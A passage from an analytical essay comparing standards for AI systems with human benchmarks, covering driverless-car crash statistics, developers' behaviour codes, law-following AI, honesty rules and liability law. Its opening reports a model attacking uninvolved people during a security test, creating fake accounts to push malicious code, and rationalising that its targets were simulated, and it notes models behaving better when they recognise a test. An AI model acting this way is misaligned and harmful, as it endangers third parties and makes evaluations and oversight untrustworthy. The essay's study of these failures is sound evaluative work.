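A better excuse would be that the model believed everyone involved was part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed this. AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in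 situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

People also fail to live by their own judgements, as the ethics professors did over meat, but a professor who eats meat knows what he is eating. Mythos 5 gave a correct answer about harm but also argued, badly, that the harm wasn't real. This is harder to catch because the bad argument looks like an innocent mistake to someone reading the model's reasoning.

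Nobody has measured how often human security testers attack uninvolved strangers during an exercise, so there is no baseline, but a tester who did it in nine of 43 jobs would presumably be fired. By that rough measure, a model far more capable than GPT-4 fell below the ordinary-human standard of conduct two years after GPT-4 did better than the undergraduates on a written task. These were different models doing very different tasks, so the contrast doesn't show that conduct has got worse. It does mean that high ratings for moral advice give a firm little reason to let a model act unsupervised.

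Newer models did better when the researchers replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI's and Anthropic's reports give different explanations. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been quicker to recognise a test. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with a real client.

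Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A retirement firm could apply this advice fairly cheaply. It could ask its AI assistant whether an adviser should ever steer a worried client towards the firm's own funds, then run the assistant through a few hundred realistic conversations in which doing so would meet a sales target. The firm would then count how often the assistant's conduct contradicted its answer. It wouldn't need to settle any dispute between moral theories first, because it would be judging the assistant by the assistant's own answers. The firm would also have to read those answers, because an assistant that called steering clients acceptable would pass the test even if it steered them.

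## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

Police forces record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so regulators can put numbers on the rival standards for driverless cars, though they still have to choose which human drivers to count. A retirement firm has no such baseline for its assistant, because nobody has measured how often human advisers steer worried clients towards their firm's own funds.

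### Average drivers and careful ones

The simplest baseline is the average for everyone who drives. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles. In 1976, the rate was 3.35. Driverless cars that only matched the 1976 average would have almost three times the 2024 death rate, so a regulator who uses the average has to keep updating it.

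Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". If cars meet that standard, the commission held, some unavoidable risk is no reason to keep them off the road. It didn't say how large the improvement must be or which human drivers to compare the cars with.

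Two of its other rules require more. Manufacturers must keep improving the cars they have already sold, where possible and reasonable. And the people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who aren't involved, so a car presumably couldn't save its passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement.

Britain's benchmark for driverless cars is a better driver than many people are. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, requires ministers to write principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". British law already holds human drivers to this standard, as the government's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* explains.

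The government published its draft principles in June 2026 and, according to the law firm CMS, took comments until 9 September. In the consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), ministers propose a minimum level of safety "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, leaving out "or higher". They argue that these drivers are already safer than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a higher standard. They also want to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark, which they expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, several of them because they wanted a more ambitious one.

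The draft sets no target for crash rates. Ministers say that small trials could not produce enough data to test a car against one, and that crash figures would be available only after they had authorised the car. The draft instead lists ten principles that mostly describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. People can therefore still disagree about who counts as careful and competent. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more demanding definition, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

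A UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses a simple model of a driver with a fixed response time. Engineers at the robotaxi company Waymo object that people's response times depend on the situation. Drivers react quickly when the car ahead brakes hard, but more slowly when a danger builds up gradually. A fixed time will therefore be too strict in some emergencies and too lenient in others.

### A driver who never looks away

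Waymo's alternative is a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. It is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe it as a driver who doesn't exist in the human population, since everyone looks away sometimes. It works like this:

1. Researchers study recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. They mark when something surprising began and when the need to react had become clear.
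2. They use the time between these two moments to predict how quickly an attentive driver would respond.
3. The model then brakes as people do in emergencies, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in just over a quarter of a second.
4. The researchers simulate braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and they keep the best result.

The last step gives the model an advantage over any real driver, who has to choose a direction without knowing how it will turn out. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo uses the model as a pass mark before it sends out cars with nobody behind the wheel. Its system must do at least as well as the model in each group of similar emergencies, but not in each individual emergency. Testing by group makes it harder for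 good results with cars to hide bad results with cyclists.

Scanlon and colleagues compared the model with Waymo's system in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then put Waymo's system in the place of one of the drivers. When it replaced the driver whose surprising action had started the trouble, there was no crash in any of the 52 simulations. It also replaced the driver who had to respond, in 39 simulations. Three of these ended with another vehicle hitting it from behind, which it could do nothing about. It avoided 20 more crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The other 16 required hard braking or swerving, and these were the cases in which the researchers tested the model:

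| | Waymo's system | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six crashes the model failed to avoid, it had not started to brake or swerve before impact.

A difference of two crashes is small, and Waymo employees ran the comparison in the company's own simulator. The roads were also fairly easy, with speed limits of 45 mph or less.

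A more basic limitation is that the model takes over only when the emergency begins. Until then, it travels at whatever speed Waymo's system chose. A careful driver slows down where a child might run out from behind a parked van, but if Waymo's system doesn't, neither does the model, and both may hit the child. In one reconstruction, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the model started at the limit because Waymo's system had chosen that speed. The model's crash therefore carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real one. The model is an exemplar of quick reactions, but it can't test foresight, which prevented more of the simulated crashes than quick reactions did.

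In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which can also act before a danger becomes an emergency. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver predicts several ways the situation could develop. When another car does something unexpected, evidence builds up that the current plan is bad, and past a certain threshold the simulated driver looks for a new one. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, it also closely matched human behaviour in a third, where a car failed to give way at a junction.

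Waymo presents ReD as a careful and competent driver. ReD reproduces what people do in a driving simulator, so it is evidence of how attentive people drive, but someone still has to judge whether that is careful enough. Waymo also helped design the benchmark for its own cars, which is awkward, though it has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least look for faults.

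### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough with nobody behind the wheel for researchers to compare their real crashes with those of human drivers. A peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, divided crashes into 11 types, and took its human benchmarks from police records in the same cities. The British consultation reports that the study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

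Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. The table shows the main types of crash in which someone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
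| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In total, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for those with serious injuries or deaths.

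These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the human baseline, which depends on two disputed adjustments. The first is for where the cars drive. Injury crashes are more than three times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and rates also vary within each city, so Waymo adjusts each city's human crash rate to match the areas its cars drive in. After its commercial launch in San Francisco, this raised the baseline by more than 30%. The second is for under-reporting. American regulators estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report every crash that allegedly injures someone, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68.

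A sceptic can check how much these adjustments matter by removing them. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles:

| Human baseline | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo calculates it | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for under-reporting | 2.56 | 74% |
| Also reduced for a 30% error in road mix | 1.97 | 66% |

These disputes affect the size of Waymo's advantage but are very unlikely to reverse it, because the human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

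Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. But it also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time. Waymo's count is only three crashes, so adding one missing crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Another possible objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than many of the cars people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of drivers in general and 90% lower than those of drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety systems.

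The record is much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had published both in enough detail to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, so a company could have the same mix as Waymo and ten times the crash rate. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

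### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*. If a car kills someone at a rate of *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a regulator needs the car to drive *n* miles without a death, where *n* is large enough that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n = (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p.

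Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate for a careful driver. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If none of those crashes had happened, and none involved two of these factors, the death rate would have been about half as high. This is only a guide, because some crashes do involve two factors, and a drunk driver may have a crash that a sober one would have had too. The table adds a limit five times as strict as the average, which is close to the margin that Chinese and South Korean survey respondents wanted:

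| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| Sober, alert driver (rough estimate) | 0.51 | 590 million | 940 million |
| Five times as safe as average | 0.22 | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its published totals can't be compared directly with this table. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, we could say with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below 1.10 per 100 million miles. That limit is slightly below the American average for 2024, but far too high to confirm that the cars met the strictest standard in the table.

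A lenient standard is also hard to verify if the car only just meets it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, and a car with a 5% lower rate would need 215 billion. A regulator who allows cars on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than people, to avoid the deaths that waiting might cause, must therefore rely mostly on evidence other than deaths. Injuries are one source, since they are about 70 times as common. A car needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it meets the human injury rate, though a car that rarely injures people could still have an unusually high share of fatal crashes.

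Tests before a car's release are also evidence of its safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Nobody would build one without taking many precautions first, and road miles add to the confidence that these provide. Suppose that, after simulations and track tests, a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a car is five times as safe as the average driver and a 20% chance that it is only equally safe. After 100 million miles without a death, she should raise the 80% to about 91%. But this result depends heavily on the initial 80%, so she has reason to be cautious if that figure came from the manufacturer's own simulator.

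The calculation is also valid only if the car stays the same throughout the test. A company that updates its software every few months never tests one version over 275 million miles. It can argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, but an update can introduce a new fault.

### Harms that crash rates leave out

The total can fall while the risk to particular people rises, as Koopman warned about pedestrians. Waymo's figures are reassuring on that point, because crashes that injured pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes in general. Rear-end crashes fell the least, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A larger share of the remaining risk therefore falls on people in Waymo's cars and in the vehicles just in front of or behind them.

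Even figures for pedestrians may be too broad. Suppose average drivers would kill 100 people over a given distance and careful drivers would kill 50, while a fleet of driverless cars kills 20 over the same distance. Twelve of the 20 die in crashes that nobody could have prevented. The other eight are wheelchair users whom the cars failed to recognise as people. The fleet meets all three standards in the table above, but a careful driver would have stopped for all eight, and wheelchair users may be in more danger than they were with human drivers.

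The German commission's demand for a positive balance of risks would not rule this fleet out. The British draft might, because under its sixth principle cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A regulator would still need figures for wheelchair users, who may be too few for the figures to show a clear pattern. She would probably learn more by investigating whether a careful driver would have caused each death.

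The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that weren't hit. If one of its cars stopped suddenly and a cyclist swerved into a truck to avoid it, the crash would not count against Waymo. The rule is fair in the sense that it also applies to human drivers, but it hides any difference in how often people and driverless cars cause crashes between other road users.

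The injury rate also leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. When Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, those incidents counted only if the cars hit someone. A police officer who saw a person do this would call it careless even if no child was hurt. Britain's behavioural principles would let a regulator treat a driverless car the same way, since the first principle is to obey traffic law.

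But watching how a car behaves can't replace counting crashes. The British draft assumes that if cars drive like careful and competent people in tests, the whole fleet will be as safe as such people. An examiner could watch a car drive perfectly for 1,000 hours, or about 25,000 miles at city speeds, and still miss a fault that kills someone every 50 million miles. That fault alone would make the car more dangerous than the average American driver.

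## Standards in developers' rules and liability law

Britain's draft principles describe how a careful driver behaves. AI companies have written longer documents about how their language models should behave, so a retirement firm choosing a model for its assistant can read which standard each company aims for. Courts, by contrast, take up the question after somebody has been hurt, when a judge has to decide how well the machine, or the people who made it, should have done.

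### An exemplary professional with extra restrictions

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) comes close to the exemplar standard. Anthropic wants Claude, its AI model, to ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Such a person works carefully even when nobody will check, owns up to mistakes and won't deceive outsiders on a client's behalf. Claude should then adjust for the ways in which it differs from a human professional, including these:

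- It often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation.
- It often can't stop to consult a colleague.
- Many people work hard, over and over, to trick it into misbehaving.
- Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers set in training), so the copies tend to make the same mistakes.
- It works so fast that it may need to take extra steps to let people check what it has done.

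Most of these adjustments make Claude more cautious than the professional it is meant to imitate. Suppose an accountant finds what looks like fraud in a client's books. She can phone a colleague, look for an innocent explanation and take time to think, and if she is still convinced she may go to the police. Claude may have seen only one folder, which somebody could have planted. Anthropic wants it to raise the concern or refuse to continue, and for now almost entirely rules out reporting the fraud to outsiders without permission. The company accepts that this can depart from what an exemplary professional would do, because it thinks Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for whistleblowing by machines.

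Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct it, and ranks this rule above Claude's wider ethics. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without detecting them, and people need to be able to fix that. The blog post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* suggests reading the constitution as advice for people, with "boss" in place of "operator" (Anthropic's word for a business that builds on Claude). This works well for owning up to mistakes but badly for the rule about correction, since few people think an accountant should let her boss retrain her values.

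OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions more than it describes a good character. Some rules are fixed, but businesses and users can change others, so the standard an OpenAI model should meet depends partly on who is using it and what they have asked for. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists customisability and intellectual freedom as aims, with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) added that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

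Microsoft published a draft code for its MAI models in September 2026. The company expects AI systems to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes its view that controlling them is "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". The rules therefore focus on control. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping point and get new permission to continue past it. It must fail a task rather than meaningfully violate the code to finish it.

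Suppose the retirement assistant has to move a client's savings before midnight to get a better interest rate. It lacks permission for the last step but has found an administrator's password in a shared file. A human clerk might use the password and mention it in the morning. A model that followed Microsoft's code would stop. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*微软：人比AI更重要*, 2026), the model should also explain the restriction and offer a reasonable alternative, such as phoning the administrator. The client loses a little interest, which seems acceptable if it keeps the assistant from using passwords without permission. The harm would be much greater if she needed the money that night for her husband's surgery, and much would then depend on what Microsoft means by "meaningfully".

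The content of this standard is stricter than what is expected of humans, but none of the three companies specifies how reliably its models must meet it. The constitution and the Model Spec set no maximum failure rate. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls its code a north star and doesn't guarantee how its models perform today.

### A white lie to a grieving owner

Honesty is the clearest case where a developer asks more of an AI than most people ask of each other. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a present it dislikes. Claude can keep its opinion to itself, and write fiction or argue a side when asked, but it should basically never try to deceive anyone.

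Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, had already argued for holding AI systems to stricter standards than the ones people live by. They separate *honesty*, which is saying what you believe, from *truthfulness*, which is not saying false things, so an honest adviser can still be wrong. They propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. If the retirement assistant tells a client that her money will last until she is 90 because of an arithmetical slip it could easily have checked for, that is a negligent falsehood, though not a lie. This standard can be applied without working out what the assistant believed, which is a great advantage when people disagree about whether it believes anything.

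The argument for the stricter standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Law and custom punish only some human falsehoods, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. Policing everything else that people say would be expensive and oppressive.
2. Testing what a company's software says is much cheaper, and it intrudes on nobody's private life.
3. Conscience and the fear of being found out restrain human liars, but may not restrain a machine.
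4. Machines may come to produce a large share of what people read and hear, so their falsehoods could do more damage to public knowledge.

The second step requires someone to decide which statements are false. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that decide this and use them for censorship. That danger is serious for disputed questions about history or economics, but much smaller for questions about a client's pension.

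A white lie is a harder test, because the teller means well and the damage is small. Suppose a dog has died of an infection that a vet would have caught two days earlier, and the owner asks, "Could I have saved her?" Many kind vets would say no. The standard in *Truthful AI* would forbid a machine that knew the facts from giving that answer. In almost the same case, Anthropic suggests that Claude should avoid claiming that nothing could have been done, but could point out that hindsight makes clear what wasn't clear then, and that the owner's grief reflects how much she cared.

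This may comfort her less than the lie would, and if she presses for a yes or no, a tactful refusal will probably tell her the answer. The rule has to be justified by its benefit to other owners. Suppose 100 of them ask the same question, and in 80 cases the dog would have died anyway. A vet who tells all 100 that "nothing could have saved her" spares 20 of them some pain. But the other 80, who have been told the truth, can't rely on it, because the vet would have said it regardless. An owner who understands this should still think there is a 20% chance that she was at fault. If a machine says it only to the 80, they can stop wondering whether they were at fault.

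One vet's habit of telling white lies barely affects how much people trust vets, and most owners don't think carefully about it. But a model has the same conversation with thousands of owners, and anyone can read its developer's policy on white lies. Anthropic similarly argues that because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Scale is usually a reason to require a lower failure rate from a model, but here it is a reason to give the model a different rule about lying than the vet's.

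Humans can follow the rule, though. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a personal code that is nearly as strict, with exceptions for things like games of Diplomacy, some paperwork and harmless jokes that are revealed within minutes. He accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. Whether Anthropic's rule is stricter than the exemplar standard therefore depends on the exemplar chosen.

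The rule would also be much harder to justify if the owner had asked to be deceived. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models avoid white lies by default, but a user can change that default, so someone who prefers comforting white lies can ask for them. If the owner makes the request herself, this respects her wishes and misleads nobody else. The permission would be worth much less if the retirement firm could give it on her behalf.

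Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult trade-offs on which the document offers advice. The strict rule is less harsh for the client in the hospital waiting room than it first appears, because the assistant doesn't have to bring up her savings, though it must not tell her that they are fine.

### Machines that refuse to break the law

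A company that doesn't want to choose between moral theories could tell its models to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously comply with a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, and refuse illegal orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly that AI agents could replace people who might refuse to break the law. They call machines that will break the law for their principals "AI henchmen". A minister who wants to spy on her opponents needs officials to do it, and some will decline because they fear prison or think it wrong. An agent that does whatever she wants removes that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest placing legal duties directly on AI agents, which they think the law can do without giving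 the agents any rights.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code, which worked for very few statutes. Language models can read statutes and the court decisions that interpret them. These decisions give law an advantage over ethics as a standard for machines, because courts can settle disagreements about what the law requires, while nobody has a comparable way to settle whether a utilitarian or a Kantian is right.

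However, the law permits much bad behaviour. An official can often humiliate a claimant lawfully, for example. Anthropic treats conscience and professional decency as a backstop for when the law allows something terrible, or changes to allow it, and an agent that follows only the law lacks that backstop.

The law sometimes requires people to do wrong. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, it was a crime in the United States to help people escape from slavery, and a law-following machine of the time would have refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that they don't want machines to obey every law, only a broad set with a sound core. But somebody has to choose that set, which brings back some of the moral disagreement that relying on the law was supposed to avoid. A machine that refuses to break a bad law is at least less dangerous than one that tracks down the people who break it.

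Another objection is that an agent required to obey the law would refuse to commit even trivial offences. Legislators write many laws expecting that people will sometimes break them and that the police will sometimes overlook it. In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Rich asked whether governments should use technology to make crime impossible, for example with cars that won't start for a drunk driver. Few people would object to such cars, but more would object to an assistant that refused to copy a poem for a friend's funeral because of copyright. This is a good reason to start with serious crimes and with governments, as O'Keefe and colleagues do.

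Legal uncertainty is harder to deal with, because the agent has to act before any court has ruled. An agent that refuses whenever a lawyer could raise a doubt will be nearly useless. But letting it go ahead whenever a lawyer could offer a defence is too permissive, since a minister can always find a lawyer to offer one. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to take illegal actions, but a ban of that kind doesn't specify how sure a model needs to be about whether an action is legal. Human officials face the same problem and can ask the legal department, and an agent could do the same if its designers let it wait for the answer.

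### From a published rule to a model's conduct

A published rule is good evidence of a company's aims, or at least of the aims it wants people to think it has. It also helps outsiders interpret bad behaviour. If a model tells a client a comforting lie and its developer has no published policy on lying, outsiders cannot tell whether the lie was a fault or a design choice.

Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but the web version of *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Microsoft isn't yet training models on its draft code, which it plans to revise towards the end of 2026 and use from 2027. If a Microsoft model breaks the code today, that doesn't show that training on it failed.

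A buyer also needs to know which models a document covers. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Microsoft's code doesn't automatically cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A retirement firm that approves of the code could therefore buy an assistant through Microsoft that runs on a model the code doesn't cover.

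*SpecEval* (2025) checked whether models follow their own developers' published rules. It split the rule documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and collected answers from 16 models made by six developers. A model from the same developer then judged whether each answer complied. The study found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20%.

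The researchers chose this kind of judge to set a minimum standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules in the opinion of its own judge. A failure is therefore embarrassing, but a pass means less because two models from one company may miss the same faults. If both have learned that a reassuring half-truth is good customer service, the judge will approve it. An audit of written answers also can't show what an agent will do with a password. Claude Mythos 5 created its fake accounts in July 2026, six months after Anthropic published a constitution that all but forbids deception.

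Hennis advises buyers to treat Microsoft's code as evidence and not as a control. A firm can test a specific rule, such as the ban on hiding actions from auditors, but testing a rule can take much more work than writing it. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, a firm would need about 30,000 realistic conversations without a lapse to be 95% confident that its assistant misleads fewer than one client in 10,000.

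### Three legal tests for one tablet

People harmed by a machine need a rule that a court will enforce, and the standards differ here too. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, asks the AI-controlled medicine dispenser in her home for something for her back pain. It gives her ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely when combined with warfarin, and she ends up in hospital. The only record of her warfarin was in a scanned letter, which the software misread. Suppose also that pharmacists miss this kind of warning five times in 1,000 and the dispenser misses it once in 1,000.

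The ordinary law of negligence examines the people behind the machine. A court asks whether the developer took as much care as a reasonable person would have taken in its position. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If misread letters cause eight serious bleeds a year at an average cost of $60,000, the expected loss is $480,000. A developer that could have prevented them all for $100,000 was negligent. If prevention would have cost $2 million, it probably wasn't. (Courts use the formula as a guide, and juries rarely do the sum.)

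Negligence law requires the care a reasonable person would take, even if most people take less. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole trade can be careless. Negligence therefore avoids the worst feature of the ordinary-human standard, which excuses carelessness when it is common. The weakness of negligence is that the patient has to prove what the developer should have done, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

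In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that courts judge a machine's act as if a person had done it. If a pharmacy's machine gave a patient ibuprofen that harmed her, the court would ask whether a reasonable pharmacist with the same information would have done so. If not, the supplier would pay, and the patient wouldn't need to understand the software. To encourage automation, Abbott would apply this test where the supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product does even if it took every care, whereas a pharmacy with human staff pays only for carelessness, so a safer machine could cost more to run than human staff.

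Abbott's test starts with an ordinary-human standard, but once machines are reliably safer than people, he would compare everyone with the reasonable computer. A pharmacist who missed something the software would have caught would then be negligent, however well she did by human standards.

The European Union's revised product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. An injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A court can order the company being sued to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge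 of the time, though member countries can restrict that defence.

What people are *entitled* to expect can differ from what they do expect, so the extreme demands in the Chinese survey on driverless cars wouldn't bind a judge. She would consider how the company presented the dispenser, how people would foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after it is sold, and who it is for. A company that advertised its dispenser as checking for dangerous combinations of drugs would risk liability if it missed one. The company could still be liable even if the dispenser had a better average record than pharmacists. The existence of a better rival product wouldn't be enough on its own to make the company liable.

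The three tests can give different answers about the same tablet:

| What went wrong | Negligence | Abbott's human test | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pharmacist could read the letter, but careful testing had not revealed the fault | Developer probably doesn't pay | Supplier pays | Manufacturer probably pays |
| No pharmacist could have read the letter, and no affordable software could either | Developer probably doesn't pay | Supplier doesn't pay | Depends on what the judge thinks people may expect |
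| No pharmacist could have read the letter, but the developer had ignored a cheap fix that would have read it | Developer pays | Supplier doesn't pay | Manufacturer probably pays |

The last row has the same problem as the pharmacy robot case, since comparing the machine with people excuses a mistake it could easily have avoided. Abbott's later comparison with other computers would fix this, but only after the better software had become common. The first row is a reason to prefer Abbott's test to negligence, because the patient was hurt by a mistake that no competent pharmacist would have made, and the developer's diligence does not make the patient any better off.

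The directive would not help the retirement client, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If she gives up her job because the assistant told her that her savings would last, she has to rely on her contract, financial regulation or negligence. Even physical harm may fall outside the directive if the machine only gives advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a reader suffered a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, a misprint for minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault was in the information. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends the wrong painkiller is more like the newspaper or the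 dispenser.

Microsoft's draft leaves legal and contractual obligations as they are, as Hennis points out, but developers' documents could still matter in these cases. If a company tells the public that its model will fail a task rather than break a safety rule, a judge could count that as part of how the company presented the product. A disclaimer may not help much, since companies can't use contracts to escape liability under the directive. In a negligence case, a published rule could show that the developer knew about a danger, and the patient's lawyer would then ask how often anyone had tested for it. A developer could protect itself by running those tests or by publishing vaguer rules, though vaguer rules would give auditors less to check.
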